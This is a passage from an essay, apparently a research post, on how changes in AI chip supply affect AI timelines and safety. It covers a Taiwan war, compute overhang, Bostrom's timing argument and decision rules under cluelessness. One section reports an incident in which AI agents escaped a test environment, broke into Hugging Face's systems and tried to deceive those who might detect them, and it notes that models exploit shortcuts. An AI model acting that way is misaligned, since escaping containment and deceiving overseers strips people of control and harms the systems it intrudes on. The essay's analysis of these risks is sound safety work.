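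The traders' conclusion still seems right, because extra money can't buy chips that nobody is making. A government could instead take over existing chips. If it moved enough of them from commercial services to double the compute used for AI research, it would gain about 7.6 months of progress, assuming compute triples every year (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years). That would offset about half of a 15-month delay, but only once. A government that was slow to see AI as important to the war might not do this.

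Fighting could also destroy compute outside Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a scenario in which American and Chinese leaders come to see AI as decisive and attack each other's chip factories and data centers. Research spending and sabotage would both increase, and the net effect could be a much longer delay to AI development.

### Whether dispersal makes war more likely

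The probability of war can depend on where TSMC builds, because China's leaders can see this and respond. The insurance calculation leaves this out by treating the probability as fixed, as it would be for an earthquake. Taiwan's importance to the chip industry may deter an attack, because it means a war would hurt China's economy too and it gives the United States a reason to defend the island. Moving factories abroad could weaken this deterrent, which is often called Taiwan's "silicon shield".

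Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a second danger, that China might attack Taiwan before the factories in Arizona can replace those in Taiwan. An attack would do the most harm to American AI during that period, and Chinese leaders might choose to attack then if they feared that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. China also has less to lose if Taiwanese production stops, because American export controls have already cut it off from many of the best Taiwanese chips.

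After the window closes, dispersal could make war less likely, since an attack would slow American AI less than before. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also stress that political aims will remain the main influence on China's decision. China has good reasons to wait, including a weak economy and doubts about whether its army is ready.

We can at least calculate how much dispersal would have to weaken deterrence to make the expected delay to AI longer. If the chance of war is 30% without dispersal, the expected delay is 0.30 × 15.4 = 4.6 months. With dispersal, a war causes a delay of 9.7 months, and the premium adds about half a month whether or not there is a war. The chance of war would therefore have to rise to about 42%. If the chance starts at 10%, a rise to 11% is enough.

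These figures include only the effect on compute. A war over Taiwan could kill a great many people and might become nuclear, so even a one-percentage-point increase in its probability would matter far more for those direct effects than for changing when advanced AI arrives by a few days.

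## Whether more or less compute makes the outcome better

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that faster economic growth might do harm by bringing advanced AI sooner. FAI means friendly AI, or AI with goals that are good for people. Yudkowsky saw growth as one of the main reasons people live better than they did in the Middle Ages, and would normally have wanted more of it, except in a future where everything depended on whether someone built friendly AI before someone else built unfriendly AI.

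### The 2013 argument against faster growth

Yudkowsky expected safety research to need a long series of insights, each building on the one before. Ten people can't finish such work ten times as fast, because most of them would be waiting for a result that nobody has yet. Building AI without regard to safety seemed to him easier to divide among many teams, and it probably gained more from raw computing power. Economic growth brings more researchers and more computers, so it would help the unsafe work more than the safety research. He preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035. He asked whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up the economy, but didn't recommend trying to slow it.

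Wei Dai, one of the commenters, illustrated the argument with a numerical example. Suppose that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that researchers currently do 10 units a year on unsafe AI and 1 on safe AI. Without economic growth, unsafe AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35 years.

In this example safety researchers finish about 100 units before unsafe AI arrives, whether the economy grows or not. Economic growth only shortens the time in which something else, such as more people joining the field, could change the ratio. If safety work grew by 10% a year whatever the economy did, it would reach 2,000 units after about 55 years, which is soon enough in the stagnant economy but much too late in the growing one. If economic growth raised that rate to 15%, safe AI would take about 40 years and arrive only slightly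 too late. A commenter called owencb pointed out that the result therefore depends on how much economic growth affects the growth of the safety field, which he didn't know how to measure.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought the argument depended on too many claims. Safe AI has to be the main thing that determines the future, and the relevant work has to be under way already. Success has to depend on a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable, and the main difficulty of that theory has to be the number of steps that must be done in sequence. Finally, a 1% change in economic activity has to affect how researchers divide the work. Christiano saw no reason to give any of these claims more than a 50% chance of being true, and he put the chance that all five are true at less than 1%.

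Yudkowsky answered that almost any event, even one that has already happened, looks improbable if you split it into enough steps. His own odds for the steps he considered relevant multiply to roughly 50–65%. If two people who know the subject well can get less than 1% and more than 50% from much the same list, the list is of little use for estimating the probability.

Christiano also argued that growth helps because it speeds up most things people are trying to do, including education, science and better government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than proportionally. A faster-growing world therefore goes through fewer wars and disasters before it reaches any given technology. Yudkowsky replied that such a world also has less time to think before it reaches the dangerous technology.

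In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's premises but drew the opposite conclusion. If the population stays the same and each person gets more done, one researcher can do in a career what used to take several. Research then becomes less parallel, which helps work that needs many steps in sequence. Growth can also give researchers more time to think each day, for example when their cars drive themselves, so they can get more thinking done in the same number of years.

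These replies work better for economic growth than for chips. Christiano noted that the direct effect on AI matters more when the economic change is closer to AI work, and few changes are closer than an increase in the supply of AI chips. Grace's argument applies to chips only to the extent that safety researchers can use them to get more done, which has become more likely since 2013. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2023 essay quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which would mean that safety research needs compute too.

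The replies most useful for judging chip policy were about why growth might slow. The commenter Kawoomba suggested that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research on technologies with military uses. Research is such a small part of the economy that the cause of a slowdown could easily matter more than the slowdown itself, and Yudkowsky agreed. Luke Somers preferred high growth with peace to low growth with war, because a company is more likely than a nation at war to be content with a limited AI tool.

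The same is true of compute. An earthquake, a tariff and a naval blockade could each remove 10% of the supply, but only the blockade would also frighten governments into hurrying. The value of each month gained or lost, the last factor in the formula at the start, therefore varies by policy.

### What a month of delay costs and buys

People who want compute to grow more slowly mostly want time for laws, treaties and safety tests, which take months or years however many chips there are. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and requiring more openness from AI companies. In September 2026, researchers on a panel described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* said that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the science needed to understand them. If that gap is widening, slower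 growth in compute gives researchers a chance to catch up.

If superintelligence is delayed, people will die in the meantime whom it might have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom (2026) concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because superintelligence might cure ageing and everyone alive today will otherwise die.

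Death rates give a rough idea of the trade-off. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, but might instead kill everyone. For people alive today, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points, and a month's delay if it lowers the chance by about 0.06 points. The level of risk matters much less than how fast it falls. If the risk is 20%, waiting saves lives when safety research removes one point a year, but only adds deaths when nothing reduces the risk.

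Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. Anyone who gives them much weight should accept a long delay for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* explains that his analysis counts only living people and assumes that those who benefit would live about 1,400 years. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not endorse this standpoint as his all-things-considered view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is among the people earlier medical progress should help, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he is 65.

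Bostrom found that, under many of the assumptions he tried, it was best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Extra chips would speed up development but make the pause harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals who agree to stop development while the world's compute keeps growing. At the start, the trailing rival would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have much more compute. The 12 months is an assumption, but the catch-up time shrinks by almost the same proportion when the model's AI takeoff, the period of rapid progress towards superintelligence, lasts twice as long. Slower growth in chip supply should therefore leave more time to detect cheating.

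Some people also favour speed because they think today's leading developers are unusually careful. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this case without fully endorsing it. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, led the field, and most said they took the dangers seriously. If AGI came soon, these companies would probably still lead, and they might find it easier to agree on safety measures than a larger, more varied group would.

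This argument has lost some force now that the best Chinese models are only months behind. It is also a clearer argument for developing AI sooner than for making more chips, since plentiful chips help smaller companies and newcomers too. If the goal is to keep the present leaders ahead, a shortage might work better, because the largest companies outbid everyone else when chips are scarce.

### How a compute overhang could arise

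In the same 2023 essay, Altman argued that an early start would be safer because it would leave less of a compute overhang. This is a stock of chips or spending capacity that builds up while something holds AI back. It could lead to a sudden jump in four steps:

1. A rule or a lack of money stops developers from training larger models.
2. Chipmakers go on producing more and better chips, or investors go on saving money that they would have spent on AI.
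3. The restriction ends suddenly.
4. Developers use everything that has built up, and within months AI passes through levels of ability that would otherwise have taken years.

If compute triples each year, lifting a two-year limit on training runs could let the largest run grow ninefold at once. To conclude that the limit did harm, we also have to believe that time late in AI development is worth much more than time early on. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives reasons to think so. Late in development, researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous, and governments tend to respond to things they can already see. One reader guessed that a pause gains six months early and loses three later. On those numbers, the pause does net harm only if a late month is worth more than twice as much as an early one. Another reader guessed that the ratio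 is ten for safety research.

How dangerous a fast jump is also depends on the kind of risk. A commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth*, which discusses whether faster growth shortens a dangerous period in history, compared the problem to walking or running in the rain. Running keeps you drier in falling rain because you spend less time in it, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, you would hit the same number at any speed.

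*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes both kinds of risk in a model of AI development. Some risk builds up each month that a dangerous system exists, like falling rain. Other risk comes from each step to a more capable system, like the motionless drops. Suppose the risk per month from new steps is k × v, where v is the speed of progress. Crossing a stretch of progress of length d takes d/v months, so the total risk from the steps is

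(k × v) × (d / v) = k × d

In this model, the total risk from taking new steps does not depend on how fast a laboratory takes them. A laboratory that pauses early and then catches up quickly takes the same risk from those steps but spends less time exposed to the later, more dangerous systems, so its total risk falls even if nobody learns anything from the pause. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total risk, because the laboratory spends it holding a system that is already dangerous.

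The overhang argument holds only if monthly risk rises more than in proportion to the speed of progress. For example, suppose the monthly risk from new steps were k × v², where v is the speed and k is a constant. Covering a distance d would take d/v months, so the total risk would be k × v × d, and doubling the speed would double it. Risk could rise this way if developers skip tests when they hurry, or if society has no time to adjust to one system before the next arrives. Nobody has measured whether monthly risk rises in proportion to speed or faster.

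### Which supply changes could create an overhang

Most of the policies and disasters covered so far could create little or no overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that the overhang argument doesn't apply to a policy that only makes compute more expensive, since such a policy doesn't hold back compute that could be released later.

| Change | What builds up | Likely jump when it ends |
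|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | Chips, better chip designs and money | Large if the limit ends suddenly |
| Freeze on AI spending | Money, better designs and perhaps idle factory lines | Moderate, because factories still have to make the chips |
| Halt to data center permits | Chips in storage, unless their owners send them elsewhere | Small if the halt is short |
| Tariff that a government later removes | Very little | Small |
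| Destroyed chip factory | The money buyers would have spent on its chips | Very small, because the missing chips don't exist |

The jump after a disaster would be much smaller than a ninefold jump overnight. In the earlier example of a three-month stoppage of all chip production, AI development recovers about two months of the delay in the first year, so developers make roughly 14 months of progress in 12.

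A spending freeze is more worrying because designers can keep improving chips while investors hold on to their money. But chipmakers respond to weak demand by building less, as the memory makers did in 2023. After a long freeze, there might be too few factories to make all the chips developers could afford.

### Doubts about the overhang argument

There are few historical examples of such jumps. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress, an important input kept improving, and progress then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped attempts on the record in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars began breaking records in 1963, and speeds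 rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend.

In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a reader suggested warships as a second example, because treaties limited naval building between the world wars and the American navy then grew enormously. Heninger replied that the tonnage data were too unreliable to use. Another commenter added that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties.

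I don't think this search counts as strongly against overhangs as the number of graphs suggests, because governments have rarely stopped a technology while its main input kept improving. Heninger's explanations are more persuasive. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field that a government shuts down. And AI developers buy such a large share of advanced chips that a halt to AI would slow the chip industry too.

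*Against “argument from overhang risk”* develops this last point, arguing that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and supporting software, so developers could not jump straight to where they would have been without it. A commenter on the essay disagreed, saying that if three generations of chips appeared during a three-year pause and each was four times as good as the last, a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing afterwards. That seems too high. If an industry's total compute triples every year, it grows only 27-fold in three years, and part of that growth comes from higher spending. Still, better chips would probably let developers catch up somewhat.

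*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, raises a different objection. AI might become much more dangerous once it passes some threshold of ability, even if it improves smoothly up to that point. An AI that needs a large part of the world's computers to run could design better software, and thousands of copies could then soon run on the same machines. Using up the available chips early would not prevent this jump.

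Even if the overhang argument is right, it supports using existing chips early, not making more, because extra chips make any later jump in AI capabilities larger. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* made this criticism when Altman set out to expand the world's chip supply. Its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Altman's conduct doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong, but a government can't use that argument to justify a chip subsidy.

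### Who loses the compute

The same cut in compute can be good or bad depending on who loses it. Suppose that a lasting 10% cut delays a developer by 35 days, as estimated earlier, and that American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans lose 10%, advanced AI arrives 35 days later, but their lead shrinks by 35 days. If both countries lose 10%, advanced AI arrives 35 days later and the lead stays the same. If only China loses compute, the arrival date doesn't change and the American lead grows.

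Someone who expects the leader to use its lead for extra safety work might welcome a loss of computing power in both America and China but oppose a loss in America alone. An American tariff is closer to a loss in America alone, unless developers can train their models abroad. An earthquake in Taiwan would also hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, because of the export controls on China.

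Location also matters if governments may one day want to stop AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the United States might initially find a halt easiest to impose at home, so it discusses ways to concentrate AI development there, such as building data centers in the United States and allied democracies or subsidising American developers. It also warns that some of these measures could speed up AI. A subsidy that moves computing to America could therefore make AI development easier to control but also accelerate it.

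The AI Futures Project is also worried about superintelligence, but it wants to spread power across more companies and countries. By that standard, a shortage that drives out small companies does harm even if it slows AI down. Those who think a few careful companies will cooperate more easily would count the same shortage as a benefit. Neither group can tell from the total number of chips whether the effect is good or bad.

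Safety researchers and outside evaluators are likely to do badly in a shortage because they usually can't pay as much as a cloud company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety work uses 2 of every 100 units of compute. A disaster cuts the supply to 90, and higher prices force safety researchers to give up one of their 2 units. Other AI work falls from 98 units to 89, which delays it by about a month. Safety researchers get an extra month but have half as much compute for as long as the shortage lasts. If their work depends heavily on running large models, they will probably be further behind when dangerous AI arrives.

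A government could prevent this by giving the researchers back their missing unit, which would take about 1% of everyone else's compute. The panel at Stanford HAI called for independent testing and much more investment in understanding how AI behaves. Reserving compute for that work might improve safety more than a small increase or decrease in the total supply.

### If institutions set the pace

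The dispute matters less if something other than AI's abilities determines how fast AI changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect those abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

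One of their examples is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. Whether this makes chip supply less important depends on what causes the wait. If every new drug can immediately enter an eight-year trial, finding a drug a month earlier brings it to patients a month earlier. If there are already more drugs than the trial system can handle, the new drug joins a queue and the month makes no difference. In that case, faster trials would save more lives than more chips would, and the harm from delay that Bostrom describes would be much smaller.

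Institutions' slowness in adopting AI protects us less well from AI that escapes control, because such AI wouldn't have to wait for a hospital or government to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that this is close. Expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they want to use it for a wide range of defences. They especially want to build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, which they call the most neglected defence.

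### Whether extra time becomes safety

The case for slower growth in compute depends on people using the time well, and the recent record is not encouraging. The Stanford panel discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period and tried to deceive the people who might detect them. Panellist Diyi Yang said that researchers had already documented models exploiting shortcuts to reach their goals. Researchers had therefore known about part of the problem for some time without solving it.

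The same incident supports the claim that researchers learn more in late months than in early ones. Coordination on this scale was new, and researchers could hardly have studied it in 2013 or even 2023. METR and Redwood Research published detailed investigations afterwards. An extra year is worth more to them now than it would have been before such agents existed.

Governments have also been slow to use their time. In 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still expected that the infrastructure for a long halt would not be ready when a halt began. More than a decade had passed since Yudkowsky asked for more time, and while some of it was used well, to found a research field and develop safety tests, little was spent preparing for a halt.

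None of this evidence measures how much one more month improves safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the productivity of safety work as uncertain. The panellists gave expert opinions, and an incident shows that safeguards failed but not whether a slower schedule would have prevented the failure. I think a delay helps mainly when someone has planned how to use it. Hardly anyone plans safety research around a tariff or an earthquake, so a delay from either probably improves safety less than an equally long pause that developers agree on in advance.

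### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Part of the disagreement is about values, especially how much future generations count. Much of the rest is about facts that researchers could investigate:

| Question | Answer that favours slower compute growth | What could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does safety work reduce the risk of catastrophe? | By more than about 0.75 points a year, even for people who count only those alive today | Repeating the same safety tests on models of similar ability from different years |
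| How much more does a late month teach than an early one? | Not much more | Tracing which useful safety results needed the newest models |
| How completely does AI catch up after a restriction ends? | Slowly and only in part | Following developers who lost access to chips and later regained it |
| Does a shortage hit safety work harder than other AI work? | No | Publishing how much compute safety teams and outside evaluators receive |
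| Do institutions use a delay to prepare? | Yes | Comparing the laws and tests that were ready before and after known delays |

How much compute safety teams receive should be the easiest of these to find out, because AI companies already know how they divide their chips.

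## How to decide when a large indirect effect has an unknown sign

Governments can't put off every vote on flood defences or tariffs until researchers agree on whether faster AI is good. They face cluelessness in practice, meaning they have no adequate basis for saying whether an act's total consequences are good or bad.

### Unknown effects that cancel and unknown effects that don't

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness to attack consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* gives his argument that many acts affect which people come to exist, and what those people do affects others, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) repeats a priest's account of a man who, as a boy, had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

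Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, agrees that such effects don't cancel out in reality. If an act has n independent effects, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n. But the effects cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and it gives us no reason to change our minds about helping her. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online reply that shares its title with Lenman's paper, also defends ordinary judgements of expected value against the objection that an act's unseen stakes are high.

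Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think that they tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out malaria bed nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Greaves also counts as complex large government decisions, such as whether to raise taxes for healthcare.

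The effects of compute on AI are mostly complex too. A new chip factory does have simple effects, because it changes who meets whom in the town around it. But the arguments for and against delaying AI are not symmetrical. A delay may give safety researchers more time, but people whom AI could have saved may die during it. Evidence about one of these effects is almost no help in estimating the other.

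Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, cluelessness affects more decisions, but decisions about compute are no easier.

### A flood barrier as a worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is considering a flood barrier for a town of 100,000 people. After subtracting what the residents pay for it, the barrier's direct benefit D is worth 500 lives. The barrier would also protect a plant that packages 3% of the world's AI chips. Without it, there is a 1% chance each year of a flood that closes the plant for a year, so the barrier raises the expected supply of compute by 0.03%. If compute triples each year, that increase brings advanced AI forward by about 2.4 hours.

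Let T be the number of days by which the policy delays AI, so that T = −0.1 here. Each day of delay is worth +V with probability p and −V otherwise. On average it is worth pV − (1 − p)V, so

expected value = D + T × V × (2p − 1)

Let V be 50,000 lives. About 170,000 people die each day, so a day's delay would cost that much if superintelligence could prevent three in ten deaths. It would gain that much if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.0006 percentage points. Then

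expected value = 500 − 5,000 × (2p − 1)

If p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from 1,500 lives to −500. Its sign would be clear only if the size of D were greater than 0.2 × T × V, which is 1,000 lives. So an effect on AI of less than two and a half hours is enough to make it unclear whether protecting a town does more good than harm.

### Using one best guess

The standard rule is to settle on one probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. At p = 0.5, the barrier has an expected value of 500 lives, so the government should build it. At p = 0.55, it breaks even, and above that the government should leave the town unprotected.

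This rule always gives an answer, and people use it successfully in everyday decisions. In the comments on Tremlett and Aldred (2026), *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Arepo argued that the rule works well in the short term and that short-term and long-term decisions do not differ in principle. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's “Maximal Cluelessness”* added that someone with a very broad range of probabilities still has an average estimate, which will differ from one problem to the next.

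The main objection is that the number is arbitrary. *Should you go with your best guess?*, by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes this case. DiGiovanni also replied to Arepo that someone who picks one precise probability over many others has no reason for the choice. In the example, nobody could defend 0.54 against 0.56, yet the town's safety depends on which one an official writes down. Arepo's short-term evidence doesn't help much, because forecasters learn to tell 0.54 from 0.56 by making many forecasts and checking the results, and nobody has done this for the arrival of superintelligence.

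Setting p at 0.5 because the arguments are inconclusive relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. The value of p then depends on how we list the possibilities. If the list is "delay is good" and "delay is bad", p is 1/2. If it is "delay helps safety research", "delay costs lives" and "delay causes a compute overhang", p is 1/3 and the barrier is worth about 2,200 lives. If it has two reasons for delay and one against, p is 2/3 and the barrier does net harm. Greaves defends the principle for simple cases, where each story has an exact counterpart, but thinks it clearly doesn't apply to complex ones.

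### Using a range of probabilities

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief expressed as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Someone who can't choose between 0.4 and 0.6 can keep the whole range. Under maximality, the usual decision rule for such ranges, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. The barrier is better than no barrier at 0.4 but worse at 0.6, so neither option is better overall and the government may choose either.

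Mogensen applied maximality to charity. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on the average wish for a critically ill child. Most people who compare the two on effectiveness prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. But saving lives also affects population, growth and perhaps the risk of human extinction, and a tiny change in that risk could outweigh everything else. If our probabilities about these effects are spread widely enough, neither charity is better under maximality. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual ranking of charities is right, and he doesn't insist that maximality is correct. He claims only that he knows of no decision theory that supports the ranking and also properly accounts for the uncertainty.

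Maximality has the advantage that it doesn't require a preference where the evidence supports none, but it rules out very little. If engineers improved the barrier so that it saved 900 lives instead of 500, the government would still be free to reject it. Greaves discusses two alternatives, but they are no more helpful here. Under a stricter rule, an option is acceptable only if it is best at every probability, so both building and not building would be wrong. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either option is acceptable, which Greaves thinks comes closest to how being clueless feels.

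Maximality also depends heavily on where the range ends. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so a verdict shouldn't turn on whether one extreme value is just inside it. He proposes measuring how strongly the evidence favours an option. One version takes the difference between the midpoints of the two options' expected values and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. The barrier's values run from −500 to 1,500, with a midpoint of 500 and a half-width of 1,000, and having no barrier is worth exactly 0. So

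strength of preference = (500 − 0) / (1,000 + 0) = 0.5

A score of 1 or more would mean that building the barrier is at least as good as not building it at every probability in the range. A score of 0.5 gives the government some reason to build. But the score also depends on the range. If p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, the midpoint and the score would both be zero.

Making the range as wide as possible doesn't solve the problem either. In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, Rinard shows that people whose credence covers everything from 0 to 1 can never learn from experience in some cases. The narrower range in the example avoids that difficulty, but only because we have already judged what to exclude.

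Vinding's essay shared second place in a contest for replies to DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred (2026), in *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, reports that the contest drew 76 essays in August 2026 and that none changed the judges' minds significantly. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had all written in support of cluelessness, so their opinion is weaker evidence against the replies than a neutral panel's would be. Still, no reply has yet won general acceptance.

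### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people would probably tell the government to ignore AI and protect the town. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this intuition into a decision rule called bracketing. In the simpler version, we ask whether an option is clearly better or worse for each person affected. We leave out everyone for whom the answer is unclear and add up the effects on the rest.

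The barrier lowers each resident's risk of death by 0.5 percentage points on average. The uncertain effect on AI changes anyone's expected risk by at most about 1 in 8 million (1,000 lives spread over 8.2 billion people). Every resident is therefore clearly better off, while the effect on everyone else is unclear, so the government should build the barrier.

That version can lead us to choose a plan that is certain to do less good. Suppose one plan gives a resident 1 unit of benefit and one of two strangers 10, while another gives the resident nothing and one of the strangers 20. We don't know which stranger would gain under either plan, so it is unclear which plan is better for each of them. If we leave both strangers out, we choose the first plan, although it does 11 units of good in total and the second does 20, whichever stranger gains.

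Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups of people for whom the total effect is clear. In the barrier example, each such group contains all the residents and about half of everyone else. The barrier is at least as good as no barrier for every one of these groups, so this version also favours building it.

Bracketing gives the common-sense answer, but it can rank options in a circle. The next table adapts an example from Kollin and colleagues to three plans for the town:

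| Plan | Benefit to the town | Benefit to the rest of the world if delay is good | Benefit to the rest of the world if delay is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The difference between A and B for the rest of the world is unclear, so the effect on the town settles the comparison, and A ranks above B. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C ranks above A, because in both columns it is better for the rest of the world by more than the town loses. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time could make a series of trades that left them with a worse version of the plan they started with. Kollin and colleagues show that people can avoid this if they plan ahead and rule out any course of action that they would later have clear reason to abandon.

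A more serious difficulty is that a change in AI's timing may be clearly good for some people and clearly bad for others. A patient with a few months to live has a lot to gain from an earlier superintelligence and little to lose. A healthy child has more reason to want it to be safe. If we count both, we have to weigh their interests against each other, and we are clueless about the total effect again. One of the contest's judges raised the same worry about bed nets, which seem good for some people in the distant future and bad for others. Bracketing therefore works best when the effect on each person outside the town is unclear, not just the total effect.

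### Choosing options that hold up across views

The government could look for an option that does reasonably well on every view of AI, so that it doesn't have to decide which view is right. Suppose it could build a shorter barrier that protects the homes but leaves the plant outside. The direct benefit would fall to 450 lives saved, and the barrier would have no effect on AI.

| Option | Value if p = 0.4 | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.6 |
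|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier for town and plant | 1,500 | 500 | −500 |
| Barrier for town only | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| No barrier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shorter barrier beats no barrier at every probability. Even under maximality, the government may no longer leave the town unprotected, as it could when the long barrier was the only alternative. Mogensen notes that adding an option can have this effect, but doubts that it would restore the usual ranking of charities. Adding options is more promising in public policy, because engineers and lawmakers can often redesign a project to separate its direct benefit from its effect on compute. The contest's winning essay supports a similar step by arguing that even people with imprecise credences can reject an option that isn't best at any probability in their range, and having no barrier is now such an option.

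It is less clear how to choose between the two barriers. A cautious government might pick the option with the best worst case, which is the shorter barrier. Or it might minimise its largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the result of its choice and the best result it could have had. The long barrier's largest regret is 950 lives (450 + 500) and the shorter one's is 1,050 (1,500 − 450), so the long barrier is narrowly better under this rule. Either rule could be called "robust", so officials need to say which one they are using.

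Looking only at the worst case is risky when no redesign is possible. If the only options are the long barrier and no barrier, the worst cases are −500 lives for building and 0 for not building, so the government would leave the town to flood. Mogensen objects that this rule requires people to act as if the worst estimate were always correct. Comparing the largest possible regrets gives a more sensible answer. Building could turn out worse than not building by at most 500 lives, but not building could turn out worse by as many as 1,500, so the government should build.

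### Buying information and keeping options open

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) treats complex cluelessness as having a fragile credence, a best guess that new evidence could easily change. On this view, the natural response is to look for that evidence.

In the example, with p at 0.5, the best option today is the long barrier, which is worth 500 lives in expectation. Suppose research could establish the sign for certain. The government would then build the shorter barrier if delay is good, gaining 450 lives, and the long one if delay is bad, gaining 5,500. The average of these is 2,975, so knowing the sign is worth almost 2,500 lives for this one decision.

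But if the barrier would last 50 years, each year without it would lose about 10 lives. The government should wait a year only if the chance of getting the answer in that time is above 0.4% (10 / 2,475). It could do better by building the shorter barrier at once and leaving room to extend it. Waiting a year before deciding on the extension would then lose only one life, so a chance of 0.04% would be enough, as long as the extension costs no more later.

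These calculations overstate the value of research, since no study will settle the sign for certain. But one finding can inform many decisions. If AI companies published how much compute their safety teams receive, the same figures would help to judge every tariff, subsidy and power line. Such research is therefore easier to justify as a shared public project than as part of planning a single barrier.

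Keeping options open can also go wrong. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's “Maximal Cluelessness”* warned that if people save resources until they know more, other groups may target them to seize those resources. The answer also has to come before superintelligence, because after that it is of no use.

The earlier decision rules can also fail to support research. Mogensen cites a proof that people who consider only the worst case may have to pay to avoid free information. Kollin and colleagues admit that their version of bracketing may not recommend gathering information even when that seems clearly right. A government that uses bracketing to choose policies would therefore need a separate reason to fund the research.

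### Combining policies whose effects offset

Mogensen discusses a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. The first pays $15 if some event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. If the event's probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet might have a positive or a negative expected value. Under maximality, a person may turn down both bets, one after the other, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Elga's case is an argument against imprecise credences, but it also suggests a way to make decisions with them.

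The government could pair the long barrier with a second policy that delays AI by 0.1 days, such as a small charge on electricity for data centers. For two policies together,

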